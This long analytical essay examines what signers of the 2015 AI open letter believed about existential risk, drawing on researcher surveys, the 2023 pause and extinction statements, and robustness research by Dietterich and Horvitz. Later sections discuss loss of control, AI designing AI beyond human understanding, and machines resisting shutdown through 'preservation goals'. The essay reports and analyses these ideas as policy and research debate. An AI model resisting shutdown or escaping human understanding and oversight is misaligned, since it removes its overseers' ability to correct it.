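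The researchers were doubtful about an intelligence explosion. They gave a median probability of 10% that AI would become vastly better than people at all tasks within two years of high-level machine intelligence, and the middle half of the answers ranged from 1% to 25%. When asked whether the argument for an intelligence explosion was broadly correct, 50% said this was unlikely or quite unlikely, 21% said the chance was about even, and 29% said it was likely or quite likely.

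Grace and her colleagues also showed respondents a passage in which Russell argues that highly advanced AI might be dangerous. Seventy per cent agreed that it described a problem of at least moderate importance, but only 5% placed it among the most important in the field. Working on the problem now was less valuable than working on other problems, according to 63% of respondents, while about 8% thought it was more valuable. Asked about AI safety research in general, 48% wanted society to give it higher priority and 12% lower.

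If the same people answered both questions about Russell's argument, at least 33% of them thought the problem was real but could wait, since 70% and 63% add up to 133%. This is roughly the attitude of Dietterich and Horvitz, who wanted research on loss of control but thought near-term problems mattered more. Their view was common among AI researchers of the time, so their signatures don't need an explanation specific to them.

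The earlier calculation about signatures assumed that 30% of AI researchers feared existential risk. Based on the survey answers, that figure should be about 5% if "fear" means ranking Russell's problem among the most important in the field, or 39% if calling the problem important is enough.

Grace and her colleagues took more care than Müller and Bostrom over who replied. Their invitation offered payment and mentioned neither extinction nor safety, so researchers could not choose whether to take part based on their feelings about the subject. Three quarters of those who began the survey reached the question about outcomes. Nonrespondents had been in the field longer, an average of 11.1 years against 8.6, and had more citations. The 2015 letter's prominent signers were more senior still. However, neither seniority nor citations predicted when respondents expected high-level machine intelligence,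 so the missing replies may not have skewed those forecasts much.

The bigger problem is that many respondents had no settled opinion. A third had thought little or very little about when such machines might arrive. Respondents' answers also changed with the wording. Researchers who were asked when machines would outperform people at every task gave a 50% chance within 45 years. Those who were asked when machines could take over every occupation, which is logically almost the same thing, gave a 50% chance within 122 years. The 5% is best read as "small but not tiny", and the difference between 5% and, say, 3% doesn't support strong conclusions.

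### The later surveys

In 2019, another team surveyed 296 researchers from the same two conferences, and the median probability they gave for "extremely bad" was 2%, as *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports. The median was back at 5% in October 2023, when Grace's group surveyed 2,778 researchers from a wider range of publications. One version of the 2023 question asked for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

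A mean three times the median indicates that a sizeable minority gave very high answers. For example, if 60 of 100 researchers said 5% and the other 40 said 33%, the median would be 5% and the mean 16.2%. Both figures are correct, so a writer can make the field seem calm by quoting the median or alarmed by quoting the mean.

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, found that 68.3% of respondents to their 2023 survey thought good outcomes from superhuman AI more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. About a third of all respondents were therefore hopeful about AI but saw a serious chance of disaster, and a reporter could accurately quote them on either side.

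Researchers answered the latest survey in December 2024, and Grace's group published the results in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian financial newspaper Portfolio, gives the main findings. The analysis covers 1,580 respondents, and the response rate was about 10%. The median estimate of the probability of extinction or similar disempowerment had doubled to 10%, the mean was 18.3%, and 72% of respondents wanted more safety research. Asked about the pace of AI development, 34% preferred it faster, 34% slower and 29% unchanged. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less.

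Since then, more researchers may have come to favour caution. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) reported in November that more than half of the researchers in one survey wanted to slow or stop frontier development. Scepticism about an intelligence explosion has lasted longer in universities than in companies. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty counted automating AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but the academics were more doubtful than the company researchers that it would lead to explosive growth.

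These later numbers don't measure what researchers believed in 2015. A signer who gave extinction a 10% chance in 2024 might have said 1% when the letter came out, before anyone had seen a machine write a passable essay.

Survey answers depend on the form of the question at least as much as on the date. Portfolio also describes a separate study in which more than 4,000 AI researchers named their main concern about AI in their own words, and only 3% named existential risk. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 10% when asked for a number may never raise the subject otherwise. Reporters in 2015 had mostly raised the subject themselves, so they learned what signers thought of superintelligence but not how often the signers thought about it.

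Survey results also depend on who chooses to take part. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the organisers asked the audience a version of the 2023 extinction question. The average answer was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' average. People who sign a letter also choose to take part, so a survey of the whole field might badly underestimate how worried the signers were, and only asking them would show whether it does.

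### Why people signed the pause letter

Two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology questioned signers of a different open letter, which the Future of Life Institute published on 22 March 2023. This pause letter called for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. It described AI companies as "locked in an out-of-control race" to build digital minds that not even their creators could understand, predict or reliably control. It collected more than 50,000 signatures in under two months.

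Struckman and Kupiec (2023), in *Why They're Worried*, studied whether early expert signers agreed with the letter. They emailed the first hundred signers whose addresses they could find, along with nearly every early signer connected with their own university. They sent 143 emails and received 37 contributions, 21 through long conversations and the rest through a form. The participants included computer scientists, law professors and company heads from five continents.

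Almost none of these signers had much hope of getting a pause. Alessandro Perilli, a technology executive, said he didn't believe anybody who signed had expected one. Several disliked the text. Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong, Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line", and one anonymous signer had not read all of it. Benjamin Rosman, a South African computer scientist, said nobody agrees with everything in such a document and that "you weigh it up".

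The signatories mainly wanted to get the attention of companies, governments or the public. Some hoped to give companies an excuse to be cautious when competition was pushing them to hurry. Others wanted to reach governments. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, said that a thousand signatures would make no difference but regulators would. Baeza-Yates signed because the famous signatories gave the letter a chance of reaching the public. Vardi signed because it was the first statement in which many technology leaders said AI was too important to leave to the free market.

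Struckman and Kupiec reported that a large majority of participants did not share the letter's apocalyptic fears, but they gave no exact count. Vardi told them, "Doomsday is not upon us", but declined to say whether it might come later. Most participants were more worried about convincing misinformation, fraud, lost jobs, and a handful of companies gaining too much power. Winfield complained of "bad engineering", by which he meant selling products that their makers did not understand. He wanted AI companies to be as careful as railway builders.

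A few signatories did fear extinction. James Koppel, who trains software engineers, argued that people should not build powerful AI if there was even a 1% chance that it would wipe out humanity. Joe Kwon researched how to get models to behave as expected in unfamiliar situations, which is robustness in the 2015 letter's sense. He said he would be happy if the pause letter drew attention to the risks and to proposed regulations, even if no pause followed. Both men signed it, though Struckman and Kupiec considered their priorities "wildly different".

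The study is small, and Struckman and Kupiec acknowledged its flaws. They wrote it for a course, and it did not go through peer review. Three quarters of the people they emailed did not contribute. Signers who were uncomfortable with the press coverage may have been especially keen to explain themselves, which would make the signers as a whole look less fearful than they were. Participants also approved how the paper represented them, so anyone who regretted sounding alarmist had a chance to object.

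### How far this applies to the 2015 letter

The pause letter was much more alarming than the 2015 letter, so it should have put off more people who did not fear a catastrophe, yet many of them signed it. This makes it more plausible that many people without such fears signed the milder 2015 letter, as the interviews with Selman, LeCun and Etzioni already suggested. It does not show what percentage of the 2015 signers lacked such fears. The prominent signers that year ranged from sceptics to MIRI staff.

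The reasons people gave for signing in 2023 apply less well to the 2015 letter. In 2023, ChatGPT had been out for only a few months, and signers could point to products already on sale that made things up or helped fraudsters. They also wanted a public fuss, which they got. In January 2015 there was no comparable product to complain about, and the public fuss dismayed signers such as Krakovna and Bengio. It seems unlikely that many AI researchers signed the 2015 letter to frighten the public.

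The 2015 letter also asked people to accept less than the 2023 pause letter did. A pause would have cost companies money and delayed researchers' work, so many signers of the pause letter disagreed with some of it. The 2015 letter asked for more research, which 48% of machine learning researchers favoured a year later and only 12% opposed. Most of its signers probably agreed with every sentence, which makes their signatures more reliable evidence of agreement with the text than those of 2023, although the 2015 text contained less to agree with.

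Vardi is on both lists, and he would have found very little to disagree with in the 2015 letter.

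## The research and funding that signers took up

The research the doubting signers did after January 2015, and the sources of their funding, are a useful check on what they said, because research takes years while answering a survey or a reporter takes minutes. Dietterich and Horvitz both published work on robustness over the next two years. They studied AI systems that make mistakes in unfamiliar situations, not machines that resist being switched off.

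### Dietterich's presidential address

In 2016, the last year of his term as AAAI president, Dietterich devoted his presidential address to how AI systems can cope with what they do not know. In the published version, *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence* (Dietterich, 2017), he argued that AI was improving quickly but was not yet robust enough for work in which mistakes could kill people or cause financial disaster. His examples were self-driving cars, surgical robots, automated share trading, the power grid and autonomous weapons. He supported a treaty banning such weapons but did not mention superintelligence.

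Dietterich wanted AI systems to withstand operator errors, badly specified goals, cyberattacks, errors in their models of the world, and things those models leave out. The October 2015 essay had already covered the first three, with the same example of a passenger in a hurry to reach the airport. He concentrated on the last two, which he called known unknowns and unknown unknowns.

A known unknown is an uncertainty that the model represents. For example, a medical program might give a patient a 70% chance of having flu and a 30% chance of having pneumonia. An unknown unknown is missing from the model, like a disease that the programmers never included. The program would still divide 100% of the probability among the diseases on its list and rank one of them as most likely.

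Engineers cannot solve this by putting everything into the model. Nobody can list every condition for a car to start, which include having no potato in the tailpipe. Dietterich also gave a rough rule from the theory of machine learning:

error rate ∝ model complexity / amount of training data

If a model becomes twice as complex, it needs about twice as much data to stay as accurate. A model of everything would need far more data than anyone could collect, so every AI system will have to act on an incomplete model of the world.

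He described eight methods that researchers were pursuing, four for each kind of unknown.

| Kind of unknown | Method | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Robust optimisation | Plan against an imaginary opponent who can make the model's numbers worse, but only by a limited total amount |
| Known | Regularisation | Penalise complicated models, which tend to memorise their training data |
| Known | Risk-sensitive objectives | Aim for acceptable results in the worst cases, not just a good average |
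| Known | Robust inference | Reason with ranges of probabilities, and look for conclusions that more evidence would not change |
| Unknown | Detecting model failures | Notice when something looks unlike the training data, and decline to answer |
| Unknown | Causal models | Learn what causes what, since causes carry over to new situations better than correlations |
| Unknown | Portfolios | Use several different methods, so that one may work where another fails |
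| Unknown | Expanding the model | Give the system more knowledge of the world |

One of Dietterich's examples weakens the complexity argument in his essay with Horvitz. Satisfiability, the task of finding values for yes-or-no variables that meet a list of conditions, is a standard example of an NP-hard problem. Dietterich reported that between 1998 and 2010, many different algorithmic innovations let programs solve satisfiability problems a thousand times larger in the same amount of time. People had kept finding the kind of shortcut that he had said an intelligence explosion would require. He presented this as good news about AI and drew no conclusion about an intelligence explosion.

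### Judging a policy by its worst cases

Risk-sensitive objectives are the clearest example of a method that guards against disaster without assuming it is likely. In this field, a policy is a rule that tells a system what to do in each situation, and engineers normally look for the one with the highest average reward. Dietterich pointed out that a conservation policy could have a good average reward even if the endangered species died out 25% of the time.

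One alternative is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average result over the worst fraction of cases, such as the worst tenth. Suppose policy A earns 10 points in nine cases out of ten and loses 50 in the tenth, while policy B always earns 3.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all cases | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 | 3 |
| Average of the worst tenth | −50 | 3 |

An engineer who goes by the overall average will choose A, and one who goes by the worst tenth will choose B. B scores one point lower on average, which the second engineer accepts in exchange for a better result in the worst tenth.

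B is also safer if the engineer has misjudged the odds. If the chance of the big loss is p, policy A earns 10 − 60p on average, which beats B's 3 points only while p is below about 11.7%. An engineer who estimated p at 10% when it was really 12% would wrongly conclude that A had the higher average.

Dietterich cited a proof by Yinlam Chow and colleagues that, in general, choosing the policy with the best average over the worst fraction α of cases is the same as preparing for an opponent who can multiply the model's probabilities by up to 1/α. For example, if α is one half, the opponent can double the chance of A's loss from 10% to 20%, so A averages 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 50 = −2. The worst half of A's original results consists of all the losses (10% of cases) and some of the wins (40%), and its average is also (0.1 × −50 + 0.4 × 10) / 0.5 = −2. Dietterich wrote that "acting conservatively confers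 robustness".

Someone can choose B without believing the loss will happen. They may think it unlikely but still not want to risk it, or they may distrust their own estimate of the odds. Dietterich and Horvitz took much the same attitude to losing control of AI in their 2015 essay.

### Insects that the program had never seen

Dietterich's example of an unknown unknown came from his own laboratory. Scientists monitor the health of streams by counting the insects in them, and an expert has to identify every specimen. His group at Oregon State trained a vision program to recognise 54 kinds of insect from photographs, and it did well in tests.

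But a net dragged through a stream also picks up leaves, twigs and other creatures. The program could only give one of its 54 answers, so it would misidentify all of these. The group let it decline to answer when its confidence was low. At the setting where both types of error were equally common, it rejected more than 20% of the insects it should have identified and accepted more than 20% of the things it should have rejected. Dietterich called these error rates unacceptably high.

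Dietterich's group then put a separate anomaly detector in front of the classifier. It scores how unusual each item looks compared with the training data and rejects anything that scores above a threshold. In one test, the group trained the system on the letters A and B, then tested it on all 26 letters. It did better than a method based on the classifier's confidence, but to miss fewer than 5% of the new letters it had to reject half of the As and Bs. A self-driving car that stopped for half of all ordinary objects would be useless, and Dietterich said there was "a lot of room for improvement".

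### Horvitz and the white dog

Horvitz worked on a closely related problem at Microsoft. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016), which he co-wrote, presents a method for finding the mistakes that a program makes with high confidence, or "unknown unknowns."

Their example is a program that learns to tell cats from dogs from pictures of only black dogs and white and brown cats. Colour separates the two groups perfectly, so the program may rely on colour and ignore noses and whiskers. It will then confidently call a white dog a cat. Engineers often look for errors among the answers a program is least sure of, so they would miss this one.

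Lakkaraju and colleagues assumed that the people checking the program could see neither its workings nor its training data, which is the usual position of a hospital or court that buys such software. They can only ask a person for the right answer in individual cases, and they can afford to do this for only some of them. The method has two steps:

1. Sort the program's confident answers into groups of cases that look alike and received similar confidence scores. One group might be white chihuahuas and another white cats.
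2. Check one case from each group, then go back mostly to the groups that have produced errors, while still trying groups about which little is known.

The second step resembles the problem of a gambler who must divide their time between the slot machine that has paid best so far and others that might pay better. Here each machine also runs out, because a white dog that somebody has already checked can't be found again, and the algorithm accounts for this.

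They tested the method on 25,000 pictures of cats and dogs. The half used for training included only black dogs and non-black cats. The algorithm could check a fifth of the pictures that the program had confidently labelled as cats. It came closer to the best possible series of checks than random sampling did, and it also did better than checking the least confident answers or the pictures least like the training data. It used many of its checks on white chihuahuas and brown dogs and fewer on white cats, where there were few errors to find.

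The method works only if the errors cluster and the data contain enough information to tell one cluster from another. If the errors were scattered at random, the method would do no better than blind search.

In 2016, Lakkaraju, Horvitz and colleagues wrote that undetected errors of this kind "can be catastrophic". They meant that courts might wrongly jail people because of software that advises judges, not that humanity might end.

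Horvitz had also been interested in robustness for years before the 2015 letter, so the letter cannot have drawn him to the subject. In 2008 he gave an address as AAAI president, "Artificial Intelligence in the Open World", and Dietterich (2024), in *AI in Open Worlds*, presented his own address as a successor to it.

### The Stanford study

Horvitz's most ambitious project was Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, or AI100. He proposed it in early 2014, and Stanford accepted in June. That was about two months before Musk compared AI with nuclear weapons, so Horvitz was not reacting to that year's headlines. A standing committee recruits a panel about every five years to assess AI and its effects on society, and the founders intended the studies to continue for at least a century.

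Three of the committee's seven members, Horvitz, Alan Mackworth and Tom Mitchell, were prominent signers of the 2015 letter. The committee had expected several years for planning. But Barbara Grosz, who chaired it, and Peter Stone, who chaired the first panel, recalled in *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact* (2018) that within months AI was entering daily life and attracting public attention too quickly for that.

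The signers Etzioni, Brynjolfsson, Calo and Parkes were on the 17-member panel that wrote AI100's *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016). The report describes how AI might change a typical North American city over the following 15 years in eight areas, including transport, healthcare, education and policing. It recommends more research on fairness, security, privacy and AI's effects on society, and says governments should hire people who understand the technology.

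The panelists wrote that they had "found no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". Nobody had built a machine with lasting goals and intentions of its own, and they thought nobody was likely to do so in the near future. They also warned that if the public approached AI mainly with fear and suspicion, the resulting mistakes could slow its development or drive it underground, which would delay work on making it safe.

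The panelists looked only as far as 2030, and denying an "imminent" threat was a modest claim. Someone who feared superintelligence but expected it in 2060 could have agreed. But the panelists also wrote in their overview that a race of superhuman robots was probably not even possible. That was a bolder claim than Dietterich made in 2015, when he wrote that nobody could rule out an intelligence explosion.

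Grosz and Stone explained that the panel had deliberately given little weight to views it considered too optimistic or too pessimistic. They wrote in 2018 that a general-purpose AI "remains science fiction", because driving a car and folding laundry need very different algorithms. That claim has dated badly, because although single AI models do not fold laundry, they now write software, translate and tutor.

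The report is only indirect evidence of Horvitz's views, because he helped choose its theme but did not write it. The committee's theme for this first report left little room for loss of control, although his founding memo had listed it. If he had thought the danger urgent, he would probably have pushed for it to come first. Yet he had also created a body that could return to the question every few years for a century, which suggests he did not consider it nonsense.

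### The 2015 grants

On 1 July 2015, the Future of Life Institute announced about $7 million in grants to 37 research teams, chosen from nearly 300 applicants. Musk's gift supplied up to $6 million. According to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder concerned with global catastrophic risks, added $1,186,000 because good proposals would otherwise have gone unfunded. Fortune (2015) attributed the whole sum to Musk.

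The Future of Life Institute planned to fund the teams for up to three years and to keep Musk's remaining $4 million for whichever areas looked most promising, it wrote in *$11M AI safety research program launched*. Max Tegmark, the Institute's president, said in the same piece that the danger of the "Terminator scenario" was that it distracted people from the real issues, not that it would happen.

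At least one prominent doubter, Dietterich, accepted a grant, which at $200,000 was about the average for the programme. The Future of Life Institute's *Robust and Transparent Artificial Intelligence Via Anomaly Detection and Explanation* describes his project in much the same terms as his address. He thanked the Institute in the published address. Etopia News (2015), a blog that had introduced the grants as a way of avoiding "disastrous scenarios of runaway AI", asked him how they related to AAAI. He replied that one of the association's purposes was to promote responsible applications.

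It is hard to say what share of the grants went to long-term topics, because many projects could count as either. Some were clearly long-term:

- A new centre run by Oxford and Cambridge was to receive $1.5 million, about a fifth of the total. Bostrom said it would "focus explicitly on the long-term impacts of AI", according to the Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI*.
- Benja Fallenstein of MIRI received a grant to study how to keep the interests of superintelligent systems aligned with human values.
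- AI Impacts, the group that ran the large surveys of researchers, received $49,310, as Grace (2015), in *New funding for AI Impacts*, announced.

Other projects dealt with near-term problems, such as AI's effect on the economy and how to keep weapons under "meaningful human control". Three teams worked on systems that learn what people want by watching them, which would be useful in a household robot and essential in a superintelligence. Dietterich's project also falls between near-term and long-term work. The long-term share of the money was therefore at least a fifth, and could be well over half if it includes everything that might eventually help.

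The funders had their own reasons to like Dietterich's project. GiveWell cited it as an example of a promising direction, because an AI trained in one setting may behave "strangely or dangerously" in another, and a good one would recognise when to stop. GiveWell's interest was part of a programme on catastrophic risk, while Dietterich's examples were insects and cars. They could agree on the research even if they disagreed completely about whether AI might cause a catastrophe.

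Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) reports 43 peer-reviewed papers from the programme. But its staff had become more concerned about proposals that nominally addressed AI safety but in practice continued work the researchers "would have carried out anyway". They named no projects, so they may not have been referring to Dietterich.

It is hard to infer researchers' beliefs from the subjects they choose. People take up a problem because it interests them, their laboratory already has the equipment, a student wants to work on it, or funding is available. Dietterich called the problem of unknown unknowns "fascinating" and needed to solve it to count insects. Someone already working on anomaly detection would have good reason to apply for a grant on robust AI, whatever they thought of superintelligence.

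Money was probably not the main attraction for him, since $200,000 over three years is about $67,000 a year. Open Philanthropy's staff were surprised at how little the projects cost. The average was about $60,000 a year, less than they would expect to pay for a single graduate student. GiveWell reported that several applicants had considered withdrawing because the grants were small for the effort involved.

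The address also acknowledges two public grants from the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main US funder of computer science research. Open Philanthropy reports that an NSF programme director later contacted Russell, partly because of the 2015 letter, and that Russell argued for including similar language in an NSF call for proposals. As robustness became a normal subject for public grants, working on it became even weaker evidence that a researcher feared extinction.

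### Whether robustness research helps with superintelligence

In his founding memo for the Stanford study, Horvitz asked whether systems could understand when they do not know enough to act, and turn to people for help. Progress on such questions, he wrote, "would have implications for concerns about" losing control of intelligent machines. A superintelligence would also face situations its training had not covered, perhaps more often than a simple program, because it could do more. If it were confident but wrong, and acted, the damage could be enormous.

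A sceptic could answer that these methods do not address the worst problem. CVaR makes a system more careful about the reward its designers chose, but does not help if they chose the wrong one. The robot vacuum cleaner in the priorities document could maximise its worst tenth of results and still make the same mess. An anomaly detector flags unfamiliar situations, but a system can also pursue a bad goal in familiar ones. The method for finding the white dogs needs a person who can recognise a dog, and if a machine is much cleverer than its supervisors, there may be nobody who can tell which of its answers are wrong.

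Some of the research might bring the danger about sooner. Two of Dietterich's eight methods, portfolios and expanding the model, are also good ways to make AI more capable, and companies will give more power to systems that seem reliable.

Both sides have a point, but the sceptic's is stronger for anyone whose main fear is extinction. A machine that cannot tell when a situation is beyond its competence is dangerous at any level of ability, so this research is probably necessary, but it is far from sufficient. Dietterich did include wrong goals in his broader idea of robustness. *What High-Reliability Human Organizations can Teach Us about Robust Artificial Intelligence*, his slides for a workshop on decision theory and the future of AI, defines a robust system as one that stays safe and successful despite errors in how people formulated the problem, and even despite "breakdowns in human teams".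 That last item matters because in 2015 he had relied on people to be careful about how much autonomy they gave to machines.

The narrower problems are not solved either. Dietterich called his 2024 talk a progress report and described advances in anomaly detection and in learning from near misses. His list of future directions still included machine learning that does not depend on new data resembling the training data. In 2026, chatbots can discuss almost any subject but still sometimes state falsehoods with complete confidence, much as the program in Horvitz's paper would call a white dog a cat.

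## What the same signers have said and signed since 2023

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI ought to be "a global priority", alongside dealing with pandemics and nuclear war. Horvitz signed it as Microsoft's chief scientific officer. Bart Selman also signed it. He and Horvitz had co-chaired the AAAI panel that reported "overall skepticism" about runaway AI in 2009.

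The 2015 letter brought together people with very different fears by leaving those fears out, while the Center for AI Safety stated such fears openly in its *Statement on AI Risk*. According to the statement's introduction, people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and the statement was meant to make it common knowledge how many experts took them seriously. When a belief is common knowledge, each person who holds it knows that the others do too, so nobody has to fear being the only one to speak up. The Center confirmed signatures by email or personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*.

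At least 28 of the 86 prominent signers of 2015 also signed the 2023 statement. The true number may be higher, because the count covers only the several hundred names above a "Show More" button on the Center's page. Some of the 28, such as Russell, Yudkowsky and Soares, are no surprise, but the group also includes Horvitz, Selman and Bengio, three of the seven early signers whom journalists and bloggers had cited as doubters in the first half of 2015. Bill Gates, whom the BBC had presented as Horvitz's opponent in January 2015, signed the 2023 statement too.

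### How much fear the sentence requires

People can sign a statement about extinction without expecting it to happen. Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind signed in 2023. When Fortune (2026) asked her three years later how likely she thought extinction was, she replied, "It's not zero", and added that anything beyond that would be a guess. Moshe Vardi also signed in 2023, the same year he told the students studying the pause letter that doomsday was not upon us.

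A rough calculation shows how small a probability would do. About 8 billion people are alive. If the chance that AI kills them all is one in 1,000, the expected number of deaths is 8 million, which is reason enough to mention AI alongside pandemics. If the chance is one in a million, the expected number is 8,000, a fifth of the annual deaths on American roads, and "global priority" looks absurd. (Someone who also counts the future generations who would never be born would get much larger numbers.)

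So Horvitz could have signed in good conscience while still believing that the risk was "very small and far in the future", as he and Dietterich wrote in 2015, if by "very small" he meant something closer to one in a thousand than one in a million. His signature rules out the most dismissive reading of the 2015 essay, at least as a description of his views in 2023, but it does not show that he had become a pessimist.

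### Horvitz's essays of 2024 and 2026

The Center's list gives Horvitz's name and job but not his reasons for signing, and his later writing is more informative. Horvitz (2024) observed in *A Moment in Time for AI* that the capabilities of neural networks were "emerging faster than our understanding of their underlying principles". He presented this as part of an exciting period for science that had stimulated curiosity and opened new directions for research. He wrote this in June 2024, a year after signing a statement about extinction, so the cheerful opening of the 2015 essay doesn't necessarily mean that its writers weren't worried.

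Two years later, he treated the same gap as a danger. In June 2026 Horvitz and Robert West, a researcher at the Swiss technical university EPFL, published an editorial in *Science* called "A narrowing window to understand AI". The window is the time when people can still understand AI systems. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up with AI*, they write that AI systems now design and refine other AI systems, and that progress is fast enough to outpace people's understanding of how the systems work. They also write that AI is getting better at understanding people, including their fear, uncertainty and need to belong.

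The philosophical blogger Pettersen (2026), in *When the Creation Becomes Opaque*, quotes the editorial's warning about what happens "without sustained efforts to keep AI intelligible". In his summary, people may come to depend on technologies they neither adequately understand nor effectively govern. That outcome is close to a loss of control, though much milder than extinction.

TechRadar's summary describes AI systems designing other systems "independently", which probably goes too far, since Anthropic reported in the same month that Claude could not yet design its own successor. But the worry applies even without full independence. An engineer could approve each of a thousand changes proposed by AI because the tests pass, and still have no idea why the resulting system works.

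In 2015, Dietterich and Horvitz treated self-improving AI as a theoretical possibility and cited computational complexity as a reason to doubt an intelligence explosion. The 2026 editorial is about how self-design affects human understanding. The complexity argument doesn't address that concern, because a system subject to every known computational limit could still baffle the people who use it.

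The editorial also undermines the other, better reason for calm in 2015. Horvitz had said that he expected people to be "very proactive" about how they used AI, and so did not expect them to lose control of it. Dietterich had relied on people not to grant autonomy to systems they did not understand. Both arguments depend on people being careful, which requires them to understand the systems they use. If that understanding is slipping away, someone who accepted this reasoning in 2015 ought to be more worried now, even if their other views have not changed.

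The point about fear and belonging matters for a similar reason. In 2015, Dietterich dismissed the idea of a devious machine talking people into giving it more resources as great science fiction. His co-author Horvitz now takes the underlying ability seriously enough to tell the readers of *Science* how well AI can model human weaknesses, though that does not mean he expects machines to use this knowledge against people.

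Much has also stayed the same. In 2015 the two men asked for deeper study of self-improving AI and for research on how people might lose control "via any pathway". The editorial's call for sustained work on keeping AI intelligible is the same kind of request. Horvitz has become more urgent about it, and the "window" adds a deadline that the 2015 essay did not have.

### Dietterich and the AAAI presidents

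Dietterich is not among the signers the Center lists. He probably knew about the statement, because it made news around the world and Prasad Tadepalli, a computer science professor at his university, signed it. He did sign a letter from 19 current, future and former presidents of AAAI. The letter is undated but comes from Francesca Rossi's term as president, from 2022 to 2024.

The presidents wanted to give "a balanced perspective". They listed five worries: AI systems may make errors, give biased recommendations, threaten privacy, help bad actors and affect jobs. Errors, bad actors and jobs match the bugs, cyberattacks and economic risks in the 2015 essay, while bias and privacy are additions. The letter does not mention extinction, superintelligence or loss of control, so it is milder than the essay Dietterich and Horvitz wrote on their own, which gave loss of control a few paragraphs.

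The presidents did not ask for a pause either. They wanted governments to pay for research on large models, encourage good practice in risk assessment, and "insightfully regulate applications". They wanted companies to open their models to university researchers and to say more about their work on safety. They also urged AAAI's members to study AI's longer-term effects as well as its short-term ones.

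Horvitz also signed the presidents' letter, so the signatures don't show that Dietterich kept his 2015 position while Horvitz changed his. Selman and Alan Mackworth signed it too, and both also signed the extinction statement. Selman went further and is listed among the prominent signatories of *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, the Future of Life Institute's pause letter of March 2023. In 2015 he had told Popular Science that superintelligence was "not that big of a worry for us".

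If at least three of the 19 presidents could sign both a letter about bias and jobs and a sentence about extinction, then signing the first is hardly any evidence of whether someone accepts the second. A joint letter from 19 people usually contains only what all of them will accept. Dietterich's signature shows that he still cared about reliable AI and still preferred research and sensible regulation to alarm. He could have signed whether he thought extinction was a fantasy or a one-in-a-hundred chance that belonged in another letter. His technical work since then, including the 2024 talk on AI in open worlds, continues the programme of his presidential address and doesn't show which he believed.

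### Bengio and Hinton

Bengio's public position has changed the most. In 2015 he complained to Popular Science about fear-mongering. In 2023 his name was first on the pause letter's list of prominent signatories and second on the extinction statement. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines*, reports Bengio's warning that machines with "preservation goals" of their own could cause human extinction within ten years.

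A preservation goal is a drive to keep existing or to avoid being switched off. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark had already raised this problem in the priorities document attached to the letter that Bengio signed in 2015.

Geoffrey Hinton, the first name on the extinction statement, puts the chance of human extinction within three decades at 10% to 20%, according to Fortune. Both the median and the mean answer in the December 2024 survey of AI researchers fall within that range, though the press often treats him as the extreme case. The survey's question was somewhat broader than his, so the comparison is only rough.

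Both men also signed a much more demanding text. On 22 October 2025, according to its newsletter, the Future of Life Institute released a call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported the idea. The press release by Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, names Bengio and Hinton, along with Russell and Steve Wozniak, who had also been prominent signers in 2015. (The release carries a date in March 2026, which is wrong by five months.)

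The Future of Life Institute's 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* demands more than the 2023 sentence and is vaguer about why. Signers could call something a global priority without giving anything up, whereas a prohibition would stop several companies from pursuing their announced aim. But extinction appears only in the statement's introduction, at the end of a list that starts with economic obsolescence and includes the loss of freedom, dignity and control. A trade unionist, a bishop and Yudkowsky could all sign for different reasons, much as signers could in 2015.

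Russell denied that it was "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". He said it would require adequate safety measures for a technology that its own developers think might cause extinction. That describes the intention fairly, but a prohibition that lasts until scientists agree could last a very long time, and anyone who signs should be prepared for that.

### LeCun, Etzioni and the table of signatures

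LeCun did not sign the extinction statement, as DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) noted on the day the statement came out. He worked for Meta, and the Center pointed out in its press release that Meta's leaders had not signed. But at least one research scientist at Meta AI did sign, and LeCun's refusal fits what he had been saying since 2015, so company policy isn't needed to explain it.

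LeCun argues that superintelligent machines would have no intrinsic desire for self-preservation, because people got theirs from evolution and nobody has to build one into a computer. Bengio now fears the opposite, and this is probably the most important disagreement between the two. LeCun may well be right that no such instinct comes built in, but the shutdown argument in the priorities document doesn't depend on one. A machine could resist shutdown simply because it cannot finish its task once it is off. To answer that argument, LeCun would have to show that engineers can reliably build machines that don't reason this way, or that they can limit what the machines are able to do about it.

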